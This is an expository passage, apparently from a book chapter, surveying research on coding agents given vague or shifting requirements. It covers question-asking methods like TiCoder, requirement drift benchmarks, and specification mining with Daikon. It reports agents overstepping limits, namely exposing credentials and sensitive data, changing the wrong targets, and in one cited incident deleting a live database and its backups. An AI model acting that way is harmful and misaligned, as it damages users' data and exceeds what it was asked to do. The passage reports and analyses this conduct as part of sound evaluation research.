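People rarely ask for security. Suppose the contact list's owner asks for a web page where staff can look up a customer's address. A page with no password does everything in the request. The owner types "Ana", sees her address and is satisfied, but anyone else who finds the page can look up customers' addresses too.

Any competent programmer would know that the owner doesn't want this, so it's fair to blame an agent that builds it. The fault is also hard to notice because normal use doesn't reveal it. Someone testing whether a program works will try the inputs that customers and staff would type, while an attacker looks for inputs that nobody expected. For example, a program that builds a database command by pasting in whatever name the user types will find Ana and Ben every time, but it may also show the whole table to a visitor who types a fragment of a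 command instead.

That is a good reason to score function and security separately. AM-Bench's two scores come close to doing this for agents' actions, because many of its constraints are security rules, such as not opening credentials or protected profiles. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. It exposed sensitive data in 0.7% of runs with complete instructions, 54.6% with ambiguous constraints and 95.0% with missing ones. When constraints were missing, 119 of the 134 runs that exposed data also finished the task, so a user who checked only the finished work would have been satisfied with nearly all of them.

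The 95.0% figure partly reflects the encouragement to open files. The 54.6% figure is more worrying because, at least in the ambiguous version of the meeting task, the agent still had an instruction not to retrieve "clearly credential-bearing or secret material".

*Implicit Intelligence* includes 46 scenarios about privacy and security. In one example, the user asks the assistant to forward an email thread to a new vendor, and the thread contains internal comments about pricing. GPT-5.2-pro again did best, with 47.8%, and 13 of the 16 models did worse on these scenarios than they did overall. Both studies test what agents do with the access they have, but not whether the programs they write would withstand an attack. A user who can't read code is even less able to judge that.

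Security rules usually work better as standing instructions, which apply unless the user says otherwise, than as questions to the user. Owners differ on whether they want Ana's two records merged, but hardly any want strangers reading their customers' addresses. Huang and colleagues similarly advise users with little time to state the constraints first, then the result they want, then the inputs, because agents rarely ask about constraints.

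### When agents ask

In AM-Bench, agents asked questions most often when the goal was missing and least often when the constraints were missing. This makes sense if they ask mainly when they can't continue, since an agent has nothing to do without a goal but can keep working without the constraints.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on riskier work. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task in deploying and running software, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. They cite a reported incident from 2026 in which an agent working on a test environment for the company PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups.

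For each kind of task, the researchers kept the environment and the correct action the same and changed only the wording of the instruction. They used four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of precision about its target, and two levels of potential damage, which gives 32 wordings per task and 2,208 prompts in all. The agents ran with confirmations switched off, and the researchers compared the system before and after each run.

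Five combinations of model and harness were tested. Depending on the combination, agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. When it used the vaguest phrases, such as "the old one", which fitted several objects, only 8.6% were. An agent that guesses among several candidates will usually be wrong, so the low score mostly reflects the agents' willingness to guess. It seems fair to blame the agent here, because it could see the candidates and could have stopped.

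Before interrupting anyone, a sensible agent would weigh the probability *p* that its best guess is wrong and the loss *L* if it is. It should ask when *p* × *L* is greater than the harm done by the interruption, assuming the answer would settle the matter. The agents in this study responded to *p* to some extent, since they asked more as the target became vaguer, but *L* had almost no effect on them. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction pointed to a contained system, and in 64.0% when it pointed to a shared or live one. Ji and colleagues note that this was a weaker test than the others because it had only two levels, but all five combinations showed the same lack of response.

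They also think agents find some gaps easier to turn into questions. If three branches match "the old one", the agent can ask which one the user means. A vague purpose doesn't suggest such a specific question. As the purpose became less clear, the model Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness asked questions in 30%, 34%, 63% and then 50% of runs, so the rate fell at the vaguest level.

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software around the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in the OpenCode harness, where it often stopped after describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness gives the model an explicit tool for asking. In AM-Bench, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with gaps when they used the NullClaw harness, while the other three harnesses averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%. Developers could probably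 change these rates a good deal without training a new model. Models also differ within the same harness. In OpenCode, Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%.

### Finding a question worth asking

An agent that asks only when it gets stuck will never ask about Ana's capital letter. One way to find such questions is to write several programs for the same request and see where their behavior differs, as a system called TiCoder does. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder and tested it with simulated users. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested it with real users.

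TiCoder first has a language model write a batch of programs and a batch of tests for the user's request. Each test pairs a possible input with an output that may be wrong. TiCoder runs every program on every test and records which programs pass. It then picks the test that divides the programs most evenly, shows it to the user, and asks whether the output is what they want. If the user says yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test, and if the user says no, it discards those that pass. If the user says the input makes no sense, it discards nothing. After a few rounds, the user receives a ranked list of the remaining programs and the tests they approved, which can later catch changes that break the agreed behaviour.

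To find the most even division, TiCoder gives each test *t* the score

*s*(*t*) = min(*n*⁺, *n*⁻) / max(*n*⁺, *n*⁻),

where *n*⁺ is the number of programs that pass and *n*⁻ the number that fail. The score is 1 when the programs split in half and 0 when they all agree. An even split is best because the answer will then remove half of the programs whichever way it goes.

Suppose a system has written Programs A, B and C for the contact list. On an input containing only Ben's two records, A returns R3, B returns R4 and C returns nothing. The system could show the owner these three results and ask which is right, and any answer would rule out two of the three programs. If the three are equally likely to be what the owner wants, the answer provides log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information. One bit is the information provided by the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely.

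TiCoder's usual question is a yes/no one, such as "should the result be R4?" One program says yes and two say no, so the answer provides

⅓ log₂ 3 + ⅔ log₂ (3/2) = 0.92 bits.

A "yes" settles the matter, but a "no" leaves A and C, so the owner has to answer a second question. This takes 1⅔ questions on average instead of one.

Two ways of comparing addresses and three rules about what to keep give six possible programs. If we include all six, the best question to ask changes. If all six are equally likely, settling on one takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of information.

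| Question for the owner | Possible answers | Information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should the result for Ben be R4? | yes, no | 0.92 bits |
| Should both of Ana's records stay? | yes, no | 1.00 bit |
| What should be left of Ben's two records? | R3, R4, neither | 1.58 bits |
| What should be left of Ana's two records? | both, R1, R2, neither | 1.79 bits |
| Which of these six complete lists is right? | six lists | 2.58 bits |

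TiCoder would pick the second question over the first because the second splits the programs three against three. Among questions with several answers, the one about Ana now provides more information than the one about Ben. The last question settles everything at once, but the owner has to compare six lists line by line, which is much harder than looking at two records.

Bits also don't measure how much the owner cares about the answer. Asking whether the program should return the records in alphabetical order could divide the candidates evenly, but the owner might find the question a waste of time. Losing Ben altogether is a much worse mistake than keeping his older record, so a question that rules out Program C may need to come first even if it provides less information. TiCoder's score doesn't account for such differences, much as the agents in UnderSpecBench ignored the potential damage.

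Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method on 15 programmers, nine of them from universities. Each participant did three small tasks, with a different assistant for each. The first assistant showed five candidate programs, of which one was correct. The second asked yes/no questions about two tests, discarded the programs that conflicted with the answers and showed the rest. The third gave the input of each test and asked the participant to supply the output.

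Participants judged the code correctly 40% of the time with the first assistant and 84% with the second. With the second, they also reported much less mental effort and took no longer. With the third, they were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the first. One task helps explain the difference. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 correctly approved it, but when participants had to supply the answer themselves, half of them wrongly said 3.

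The study had only fifteen participants, and its programs came from GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Participants also got a written description of what each program should do, so they were checking code against a purpose someone else had already decided. The study is good evidence that examples help people spot wrong programs, but weaker evidence that they help people like the contact list's owner, who may not have decided what they want.

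The researchers also ran TiCoder on two large sets of programming problems, with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one set, GPT-4-turbo's first choice was correct for 69.8% of problems before any questions, 80.7% after one yes/no question and 83.1% after five, so most of the benefit came from the first question.

### Interviewing the user first

TiCoder needs finished programs before it can ask the user anything, but some newer agents ask questions before writing any code, as an analyst on a conventional project would.

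Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, built OntoAgent, an agent that asks users about requirements they haven't mentioned. It first reads descriptions of many earlier projects and arranges their typical requirements in a tree with three levels. For websites, the top level has broad aspects such as interaction and content, the second has functions such as search or login, and the third has details such as how to sort the results. When a user asks for, say, a website to search for stocks and generate reports, OntoAgent ranks the branches by how relevant they seem and asks about one detail at a time. It reranks them after each reply, and if the user doesn't need a function, it drops the related questions. In 101 simulated website projects, it improved on earlier methods by up to 33% in uncovering requirements the user hadn't mentioned, and by 21% on a measure of how efficiently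 it asked.

A tree like this covers gaps that TiCoder would miss. If every sampled program lacks a login page, comparing them won't reveal the problem, but OntoAgent can still ask whether the site needs one. But it can ask only about the kinds of things that earlier projects contained. Ana's capital letter is a small detail of one function, so a tree of typical requirements might well omit it.

*OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses existing code to work out what to ask the developer. It is built for operating systems, where a small change can break distant parts of the system. One agent reads the relevant code, looks for missing or conflicting information, and questions the developer about it, a step the researchers call "grilling". After each answer, the agent goes back to the code and may ask further questions. Once the agent and the developer agree,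 the agent writes down the goals, what the change must leave alone, which files it may touch, and how to tell when it is finished. It also writes a specification of how the code must behave. Other agents then write the code and review it against these documents.

On 11 Linux bug fixes, OSFoundry was 1.8 times as accurate as the Codex agent running GPT-5.5. That is a large improvement, but on few tasks. The whole system produced it, including the written specification, a library of operating-system knowledge and a separate review, so we can't tell from this result how much the questions helped.

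### Where questions stop helping

The most obvious limit is the user's patience. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its Claude Code agent approve 93% of its permission requests. Perhaps most of those requests were harmless, or perhaps people had stopped reading them. Either way, the requests yielded little information, because an answer that is "yes" 93% of the time provides at most 0.37 bits. That is about a quarter of what the owner provides by choosing between the three results for Ben. Anthropic has since added a mode that asks for fewer approvals.

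People also give wrong answers, and the method has no protection against them. If the owner mistakenly rejects a correct result, TiCoder discards every program that produces it, and none of the remaining programs can be right. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let people skip a question. Skipping helps an owner who is unsure whether Ana's two addresses belong to one person, but not one who is confident and mistaken, like the participants who answered 3.

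The most serious limit of comparing programs is that it reveals only the differences between the programs at hand. In the tests with simulated users, GPT-4-turbo wrote 100 programs for each problem, and for about 13% of the problems in the first set none of them was correct, so no series of questions could have found the right one. The programs may also agree with each other and still be wrong, because a model that strongly favours one reading of a request may write it a hundred times and never produce the less likely reading the owner intended. Fakhoury and colleagues set their models to produce more varied programs for this reason, and Lahiri suggests looking for places where different models or agents would write different code. But different models learn from much of the same material and may tend to write the same code. If Ben's older record contains a note about a refund and every program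 deletes the note, nobody will ask the owner about it.

Even when the programs differ, somebody has to try an input that shows it. Suppose the candidates include the dictionary program, which keeps the last record for each address, and the owner says that R4 is the right result for Ben. Program B returns R4 because it is newer, and the dictionary program returns R4 because it comes second in the list, so the owner's answer rules out neither. Only an input with Ben's records in the opposite order would distinguish them. If the system never tries one, the owner may end up with a program that keeps the newest record only when the list is in date order.

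## How intent is lost over many rounds of prompting

*Programming by Chat* (2026) analysed 11,579 real sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant in their code editors. The developers seldom described the whole task at the start, and instead directed the assistant with one instruction after another. Each new instruction can change what the program should do, so the assistant has to work out which earlier ones still apply.

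### Four things called drift

People use the word "drift" for several different problems. An agent may keep following a requirement that the user has withdrawn. It may drop or break a requirement that the user never withdrew. The code may become harder to change, even while it does everything the user wants. People also use the word when users change their minds, which isn't a problem and often happens because building the program has shown them what they want.

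Intent drift is the growing mismatch between the requirements now in force and those the code follows. It consists of stale requirements and lost ones. A change of mind alone isn't drift. If the contact list's owner asks for the newest records on Monday and for merged records on Tuesday, Monday's program was still right when it was written. Tangled code isn't drift either, although it may cause drift later.

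### Requirements as a changing set

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, write a user's intent as a set of separate goals, *G* = {*g*₁, …, *g*ₙ}. The user can change the set in three ways:

- Add(*g*) turns *G* into *G* ∪ {*g*}.
- Delete(*g*) turns *G* into *G* ∖ {*g*}.
- Replace(*g*, *g*′) turns *G* into (*G* ∖ {*g*}) ∪ {*g*′}.

∪ joins two sets, and ∖ removes from the first set everything in the second. *G*\* is the set that applies after the last change.

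Suppose the owner sends the agent four messages over a week.

| Message | Change | Goals in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Remove duplicates by e-mail" | Add(*g*₁) | *g*₁ |
| "Keep the newest record" | Add(*g*₂) | *g*₁, *g*₂ |
| "Never remove a VIP" | Add(*g*₃) | *g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃ |
| "Merge the records instead of keeping the newest" | Replace(*g*₂, *g*₄) | *g*₁, *g*₃, *g*₄ |

The owner's third message means that every VIP should stay on the list and stay marked as a VIP. Suppose Ben's only VIP mark is on his older record, R3, which also has the note about his refund. Keeping only his newest record would delete the mark, so the second and third requests conflict. The fourth resolves this, because a merged record can keep the mark, the note and Ben's current details.

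If *U* is the set of goals that the code follows, the stale part of the drift is *U* ∖ *G*\* and the lost part is *G*\* ∖ *U*. Suppose that after all four messages the agent delivers Program B, which keeps Ben's newest record and throws away his VIP mark and his refund note. So *U* = {*g*₁, *g*₂}, and

*U* ∖ *G*\* = {*g*₂}, *G*\* ∖ *U* = {*g*₃, *g*₄}.

Program B was a good answer after the second message, but it now contains both kinds of error. When the agent fails to replace an old goal with a new one, that counts as two errors, because the old goal is stale and the new one is missing. The VIP rule is also lost.

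People can only infer *U* from what the program does, so any "drift score" a tool shows a reviewer is an estimate. Goals also leave behind behavior in the code that no list of goals includes. For example, to find the newest record, the agent may have added a check that discards records without a date. Merging doesn't need that check, but if it stays in the code, it will keep deleting customers. The owner never asked for the check and is unlikely to think of having it removed.

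### Conversations in which the request changes

Models have trouble with long conversations even when the user never takes anything back. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) compared giving a model a complete request with giving it the same request in pieces over several messages. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) reports that splitting the request lowered performance by an average of 39% across six kinds of task, mainly because the models became less reliable rather than less able. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) puts the loss at about 30%.

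Zhang and colleagues added users who change their minds. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, takes tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing programs, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and turns each into a conversation with a simulated user. The user may give one value and later replace it, or impose a constraint and later withdraw it. The researchers included a withdrawn constraint only if still obeying it would change the grade. At the end, the user asks for the final answer without repeating the requirements. In a calibration run, the easy conversations averaged 13 turns and the hard ones 37.

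The main test used 125 tasks and eight models. These figures are the share of tasks on which each model received full credit.

| Model | Whole request at once | Easy conversation | Hard conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.224 |
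| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.232 |

Full credit is a strict measure for the 42 tasks where the model has to summarize documents or describe a table, because these are scored on a continuous scale. Gemini never got full marks on these, even when it received the whole request at once. On the other 83 tasks, it got 79 right with the whole request and 33 when the request was spread over many rounds.

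Changing requirements lowered Qwen3.5-122B's scores more than the length of the conversation did, except in arithmetic. To separate the two effects, the researchers had a simulated user give the model every requirement in the first message and then keep confirming that nothing had changed, for as many turns as in the changing conversations. The model's mean score was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 with the extra turns and 0.469 with changes. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't comparable with the table. The model got all 20 programming tasks right with the extra turns but only 10 with changes. In arithmetic, the extra turns alone lowered the score from 0.952 to 0.667, and changes lowered it no further.

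Length therefore explains little of the overall loss, but changes of mind may not explain all the rest. The control gave the model its requirements all at once, while the changing conversations spread them out, which Laban and colleagues had already found to be harmful. IntentFlux also doesn't measure how many wrong answers followed outdated requirements and how many had lost a requirement. Zhang and colleagues read some of the conversations and found that agents often did leave out a goal the user had deleted. In function-calling tasks, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place.

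*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested different kinds of change to a user's request separately. On school arithmetic problems, GPT 5.5 was right 99.0% of the time when it got the whole problem at once. Its accuracy fell slightly, to 96.0% when the user twice added details and 97.0% when the user twice revised them. It fell further, to 87.5%, when the user twice switched to a related task.

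The researchers then combined all three kinds of change, with six changes in total, on 50 problems from real software projects. GPT 5.5 fell only from 86% to 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86% to 84%, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%. Three other models scored zero. At least one of them, GPT 5.1, often used up its allowed commands, mostly searching through files. With only 50 problems, GPT 5.5's six-point drop amounts to three problems. These results suggest that some recent agents cope well with a few clear changes, and that the hard IntentFlux conversations are closer to a stress test.

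### Building on earlier code

In a conversation about code, mistakes also stay in the files. If the agent writes a bad date check in the second round, the check is still there in the sixth, whether or not anyone remembers why it was added.

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents keep their own programs working. It has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 rounds in all, and every task includes at least one correction and one request that conflicts with an earlier one. The agent keeps the same files and conversation throughout a task. After each round, tests check the new requirements and all the old ones still in force. If any test fails, the attempt ends and its remaining rounds score zero. Each of 13 agents made four attempts at each task, and a round counted as passed if any attempt passed it.

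The researchers also tested each round separately, starting from a reference solution with all the earlier work done correctly. Among models building on their own code, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 54.0 out of 100, but it scored 76.7 when it started from the reference code. Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the reference code, 78.9, but scored only 44.0 on its own.

The agents' average pass rate on their own code fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 26.9% in round 3, 21.3% in round 5 and 7.7% in round 10. When they started from the reference code instead, it stayed between 52% and 57% in rounds 3 to 8. So the later requests weren't much harder, and the agents struggled mostly because of what they had already built. The decline looks steeper than a user would find it, because one failure ends an attempt, while a user could ask for a repair.

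Changing a requirement was harder than adding one. In the early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of the rounds that extended the program, 31.9% of those that corrected it and 25.0% of those that conflicted with an earlier request. But among strong and weak agents alike, the main fault in 87% to 90% of failed rounds was missing a requirement that was still in force, rather than following an outdated one.

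Small losses add up over many rounds. If a requirement has a 95% chance of surviving each round, independently of the others, its chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This is only an illustration, because real rounds are neither independent nor equally risky. Every EvoCode-Bench task has at least five rounds, so we can compare loss rates through round 5. From round 1 to round 3, about 76% of the runs that were still successful survived each new round, and from round 3 to round 5 about 89% did. The rate probably rose because the weaker agents had already failed on the harder tasks, so the remaining runs were more likely to succeed.

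These losses come more often from new code that conflicts with earlier requirements than from forgetting. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six older models 542 small Python tasks, each with seven follow-up requests, such as adding input checks or storing earlier results for reuse. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks passed fewer of the original tests at the end than at the start. Four of the researchers classified 384 failures and found that 55.7% involved new code conflicting with earlier requirements, while 21.1% looked like lost context.

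The most common conflict was an overly strict check. For example, if the owner asked for a check to reject invalid email addresses, the program might start rejecting ana+news@x.org, a valid address it had handled before. The model may retain the requirement to accept valid addresses and still write a check that rejects one.

### Code that gets harder to change

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how the structure of code changes as models extend their own programs. They wrote 36 problems with 196 stages and tested 15 models. At each stage, the agent saw its existing files and the new request but not the earlier conversation. One problem starts by asking for a tool that searches Python code. Later stages add two more languages, then more complex searches, and eventually three further languages. An agent that builds the first version around Python alone has to rewrite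 much of it later.

One of their measures, erosion, tracks how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. For each function *f*, they calculate

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*),

where CC(*f*) is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC(*f*) is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that belongs to functions with more than ten paths. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code.

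Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The researchers also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.34 in those projects, compared with 0.68 in the agents' code, and rose in 53% of them. The comparison is rough, because a few bad functions change the erosion ratio much more in a small new program than in a large old one.

Telling the agents to avoid common kinds of bad code improved their initial code but usually didn't slow its decline. With these instructions, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages in which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. No model got through a whole problem without failing a test.

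An eroded program can still do exactly what its owner wants. Erosion probably leads to lost requirements later, since a leftover date check is easy to miss in a 200-line function that also handles VIPs and merging. The study doesn't establish this, though. The share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as the problems went on, but the later stages may have been harder.

Users also ask for changes without adding a requirement, such as by telling an agent to "make it better". Javaji and colleagues tested four models on 50 programming problems over 12 turns, using either vague requests like this one or narrower ones, such as making the code faster. The better models did best on the first turn, when up to 90% of their programs were correct, but that share often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. After vague requests, Claude Sonnet 4's code grew more than fortyfold.

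These results look worse than they are because, on each turn after the first, the model saw only its previous answer and the instruction to improve it, not the original problem. Any requirement that wasn't obvious from the code was almost certain to be lost. Most chat sessions keep the original request in view, but conditions are close to the experiment's when the owner opens a new session and asks an agent to tidy up last month's program. Extra turns can also help. On hard mathematics problems, repeatedly asking the models to explain each step in more detail raised their success rates considerably.

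### Why a summary is not enough

When a conversation gets too long, many harnesses replace the older messages with a summary. This saves space, but it doesn't determine which requirements still apply. An accurate summary of the owner's messages might note that the owner wants one record per address, asked for the newest record, cares about VIPs and discussed merging. That summary includes both the old rule and its replacement, so the agent still has to choose between them. It might also mention that the program discards undated records, as if the owner wanted that.

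Zhang and colleagues tested two harnesses that compress the conversation history. The harnesses' mean scores on IntentFlux were 0.354 and 0.392, compared with 0.367 for the same model with the full conversation. The researchers then built StateForge, in which a model updates a list of live requirements after every message. The model removes whatever the user has withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it, and places the list just before the user's latest message. This raised the mean score to 0.467 and the share of tasks with full credit from 0.264 to 0.368.

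A perfect list helped more, but when the researchers supplied the true final requirements, the mean score was 0.549, still far below the 0.778 that the model achieved with the whole request in one message. The model given the list could still see the old conversation, which apparently continued to mislead it. This is a good reason to start a new session with a clean list of requirements, although any stale code will still be in the files.

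The tracking itself may not matter much. In a separate run with similar computing budgets, a plain recap of the conversation scored 0.441 and StateForge 0.428, a difference well within chance. Perhaps it helps to restate the requirements shortly before the work begins. In another test, agents carried out 100 tasks such as ordering deliveries. Their mean score was 0.697 without changes, 0.594 with changes, and 0.720 when the user restated the final requirements at the end. They completed 19% of the tasks perfectly in all three cases.

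The owner can easily check the agent's understanding by asking it to list the rules it is about to follow. If it replies "one record per address, keep the newest", the owner will see at once what's wrong. But a correct list doesn't guarantee correct code. Tack and colleagues found that after users revised details of an arithmetic problem, GPT 5.1 described their current intent correctly at least 96% of the time. In their database tasks, restating the true intent at every turn raised GPT 5.5's accuracy after task switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when it got the whole request at once.

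Tests from earlier rounds check the code itself. Ma and colleagues reran the original tests after every change. If fewer passed than before, they gave the model its last working version and one more try. This raised the average share of tests passed at the end from 75.8% to 87.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 31.6% to 47.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Of the remedies they tried, only this one helped all six models. The gains are probably larger than a real project would see, because the researchers used the same tests to catch the errors and to measure the results.

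Old tests can also preserve stale requirements. A test based on the second message would check that Ben's result is R4, and a program that correctly merges his records would fail it. An agent that makes every old test pass would bring back the rule the owner replaced. So whenever the owner replaces a requirement, somebody has to find and retire its tests, as EvoCode-Bench did for its tasks. This is much easier if each test records which requirement it came from.

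Keeping the requirements in a file that the agent reads may also help. In EvoCode-Bench, agents averaged 50.1 on tasks that kept lasting requirements in project documents and about 21 on the others. But only four tasks kept requirements this way, and they may have been easier for other reasons.

### Simulated users and real ones

Real conversations are usually much shorter than those in IntentFlux. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) examined 587,568 chatbot conversations that involved code. In 81% of them the user sent a single message, and about 3% reached ten turns. Sessions with coding agents run a little longer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, in which the typical user sent five messages in Claude Code and three in Cursor. But a project can last for many sessions, and the same study found that problems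 often persisted from one to the next.

Real users also seem to change direction less often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify users in almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents. The largest group kept a stable goal and corrected the agent's work in detail. Users changed their goals partway through in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. These figures probably leave out many small changes, such as the owner's switch from keeping the newest record to merging.

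The most important difference is that real users complain. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, whereas IntentFlux's simulated users follow a planned list of changes. *Intent Mismatch* similarly criticizes the study by Laban and colleagues, whose simulated users didn't correct the model's wrong assumptions. Benchmarks like these may therefore overstate how many errors an attentive user would be left with.

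People can only correct errors they notice. Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer objected to it, and still found 16,118. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these and misread what the developer wanted in 27%. Only 9% were visibly resolved in the conversation, though developers may have fixed many of the others by hand. Of the visible resolutions, 91% took an explicit correction from the developer.

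Both studies of coding agents covered developers working in public projects, and the two studies share some data. Most of these developers could presumably read the code they objected to, so they probably noticed faults that the contact list's owner would miss.

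## Mining specifications from code and its runs

When the contact list's owner comes back after a year, the original conversation may be gone, and perhaps nobody ever wrote a list of requirements. But anyone can still read or run the program. Specification mining means inferring candidate specifications from existing code or from records of its runs. Researchers developed the main techniques between 1999 and 2002 for human-written programs that had no specification.

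A mined rule starts out as a theory of the program, so if the two disagree, the rule has to change (Turner's direction of governance). It becomes a specification only if somebody decides that the program should obey it. *Efficient incremental algorithms for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Perkins and Ernst, 2004) uses the term "operational abstraction" for a set of mined rules that generalize from the values seen in a program's runs.

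### Guessing rules and testing them against runs

The best-known tool for mining invariants is Daikon, which Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues introduced in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (1999). Their longer article with the same title (2001) reports more experiments.

Daikon first adds code to the program to record the value of every variable in scope whenever a function starts or returns, and optionally each time a loop repeats. The user then runs the program on a set of inputs, which produces a table of values for each of these points.

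Daikon has a fixed list of templates, and it fills each one with every variable or combination of variables that fits. For a single number *x*, the templates include "*x* is always the same", "*x* is never 0" and "*x* lies between *a* and *b*". For two numbers, they include *x* < *y* and *y* = *ax* + *b*. For lists, they include "the elements are in order" and "this list is part of that one". Daikon also calculates extra values, such as a list's length, sum and first element, so it can find rules about them too.

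It then checks each candidate rule against the table and drops the rule at the first row that contradicts it. Most false candidates fail within a few rows, so the method is fast enough to test a great many candidates.

Some of the survivors hold only by coincidence, because the table is short. Suppose the values of *x* fall in a range of *r* whole numbers that includes 0, but *x* was never 0 in *s* samples. If every value in the range were equally likely, the probability of this would be

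(1 − 1/*r*)^*s*.

Daikon reports "*x* is never 0" only if this probability is below a chosen limit. Ernst and colleagues used 0.01 in their papers and recommended a much smaller limit for real use, because a tool that checks millions of candidates would otherwise report thousands of coincidences.

The first example from Ernst and colleagues was a program that adds up a list of numbers, which they ran on 100 random lists of 7 to 13 whole numbers between −100 and 100. The first numbers in these lists ranged from −99 to 96, giving *r* = 196 possible values, and none of them was 0. At the start of the function Daikon had 100 samples, and (1 − 1/196)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60, so it did not report the rule that the first number is never 0. Inside the loop it had 1,107 samples, and (1 − 1/196)¹¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.0035, so it did report the rule there. The rule is false, because a list can start with 0. It passed the test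 because Daikon counted each list's first number about eleven times inside the loop. Ernst and colleagues later fixed this by counting a value again only if the program had set it again. They also warn that the probability does not measure how likely a rule is to hold for every input.

In the same example, Daikon found the correct postcondition, that the result equals the sum of the list. It also found an essential condition missing from the textbook that supplied the program, that the length given to the program matches the list's actual length. Daikon also reported a rule that was true only of the test lists, that every list had between 7 and 13 elements. That rule disappeared when the researchers used lists of more varied lengths. Across two chapters of the textbook, Daikon recovered every condition that the author had stated formally.

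A harder test was `replace`, an uncommented 563-line program that finds and replaces text. Two programmers had to add a feature to it, and they consulted the rules that Daikon had mined from 100 runs. They expected a certain loop to run whenever its function was called, but one rule allowed for cases in which it didn't. They looked up the runs responsible and found that the program had gone past the end of a 100-element array. The program came with 5,542 tests, and apparently nobody had noticed the error before.

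Daikon didn't identify this as an error because it had fitted its rule to the faulty runs along with the others. The rule correctly described a faulty program. The programmers discovered the mistake because they had their own idea of what the loop should do. They mined the rules again without the faulty runs before continuing.

### Three rules for Program A

Suppose somebody runs Program A, which keeps the first record for each exact address, on many lists of lower-case addresses. Daikon's original templates don't include "no value occurs twice", but users can add their own with a little code. With that template and a version of each address that ignores capitals, Daikon might report these three rules.

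| Mined rule | True of the recorded runs | True of Program A | Wanted by the owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every returned record was on the original list | yes | yes | yes |
| No two returned records share an address, ignoring capitals | yes | no | yes |
| The first record on the list is always returned | yes | yes | nobody asked for it |

The rule about capitals is false, but the miner keeps it because no run included a pair like R1 and R2, Ana's two records. Another thousand runs on lower-case lists would make it look even better supported. The runs also support a weaker rule, that no two returned records share an exact address, which is true of Program A. But the rule about capitals implies the weaker one, so a miner that shortens its report by leaving out implied rules would omit the true rule and print only the false one.

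The false rule happens to be a good specification. If the owner adopts it, Program A is wrong and the agent should fix the program. The rule about the first record describes Program A accurately, but it is a bad specification because Program B, which keeps the newest record for each address, violates it by deleting R1 from the owner's own list. An owner who adopted all three rules would therefore forbid the improvement from Program A to Program B.

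The rule about the first record may still be worth knowing. After a year, somebody's spreadsheet might depend on it, and a list of mined rules is an easy way to find out what people might rely on.

### Learning the order of calls

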